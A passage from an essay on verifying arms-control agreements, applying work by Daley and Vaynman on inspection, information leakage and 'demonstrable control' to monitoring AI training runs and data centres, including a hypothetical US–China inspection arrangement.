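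The invented numbers from earlier show when Daley would be right. Suppose a new tool doubles the chance of detection from a given amount of access, but makes what the inspectors learn four times as useful in a war. For the same level of detection, the rival's advantage doubles from 12*τ* to 24*τ*, and a deal that was possible no longer is. If the tool doubled detection without making the visit more useful in a war, the advantage would fall to 6*τ*, and the host could safely allow any level of detection up to certainty. Better monitoring therefore makes agreement harder only if it helps spies more than it helps inspectors. Daley makes a plausible case that AI might do this, but he has no measurements of either effect.

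Daley's main remedy is filterability, his term for separating the answer about compliance from everything else inspectors might learn. The host should also be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. An information barrier does this for a single measurement. Daley wants designers to do it for the whole system, and to account for what an inspector could learn by asking many questions or combining the answers with other data. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined government, and that it cannot limit what intelligence agencies find out by other means.

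He also suggests that the two sides agree in advance on how to test claims that someone could evade the system. A trusted panel could test the proposed evasion methods and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. Opponents of a deal would then find it harder to raise a new theoretical loophole whenever agreement seemed close, as they could with cavity decoupling.

There is a good case that technology can reduce what a government gives up by accepting inspection. Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that small satellites make agreements more likely because they collect the same pictures with or without a treaty. A government therefore gives up nothing extra by letting a rival use them to check its compliance. By April 2021, nearly a thousand very small satellites were in orbit, most of them belonging to companies and universities. A government that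 finds a violation in commercial pictures can publish them without revealing what its spy satellites can see.

For equipment that needs the host's permission, Vaynman asks whether the inspecting side has "demonstrable control", meaning it can control what it collects and prove this to the host. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and confiscate the inspector's notes, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around or remembering things. A fixed camera is better because both sides can agree on where it points and how much detail it records. Drone swarms are worse because they could easily leave the agreed route.

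Vaynman expects AI tools to do badly by this standard. Their owners can't fully explain how they work, and a government that tried to prove what its software could and couldn't infer might reveal its own military secrets. She suggests that rivals build such tools together from the start. Otherwise, cameras and human observers may remain the usual tools of arms control, since every government knows roughly what they can see.

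### The United States and China

Vaynman and Volpe put AI among the technologies that are hardest to control. Military and civilian AI systems look alike from outside, and both are spreading through the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of what they possess, although a rival can then respond only after the harm is done.

Daley is somewhat more hopeful because he would monitor data centres instead of software. Like a missile silo, a big data centre is easy to see, and it uses a lot of power. But it may also handle commercial work, intelligence analysis and military programmes, a mix of uses more like a biotechnology plant's. Inspectors checking the size of one training run could also learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which buildings matter to its armed forces.

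In one hypothetical scenario, the United States and China make a modest agreement to test this kind of inspection. Each would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop developing AI. Operators of large data centres would keep records that they couldn't secretly alter. A jointly run office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

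Both governments would have to want this kind of warning. They might if each expected the other to catch up quickly whenever it fell behind, since a surprise would then force both to spend heavily in a hurry. But if one government thought that a lead of a few months would give it a lasting advantage, it would have little reason to announce its next training run. No inspection method can fix this, however little it reveals. The governments would also have to revise the threshold regularly as training methods improved.

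The two governments have not agreed to this kind of inspection. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American government announced a channel for AI incidents. Neither limits what anyone may build, so there is no compliance to verify. If one country reported an accident through the channel, the other would have to trust the report or rely on its own intelligence.

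Talks could still prepare for inspections. Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban. He thinks AI is changing too fast to take that long, and proposes short rounds of testing that could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Chip makers, laboratories and independent scientists would find out what each monitoring method can detect, what information it leaks, and how quickly it would give warning.
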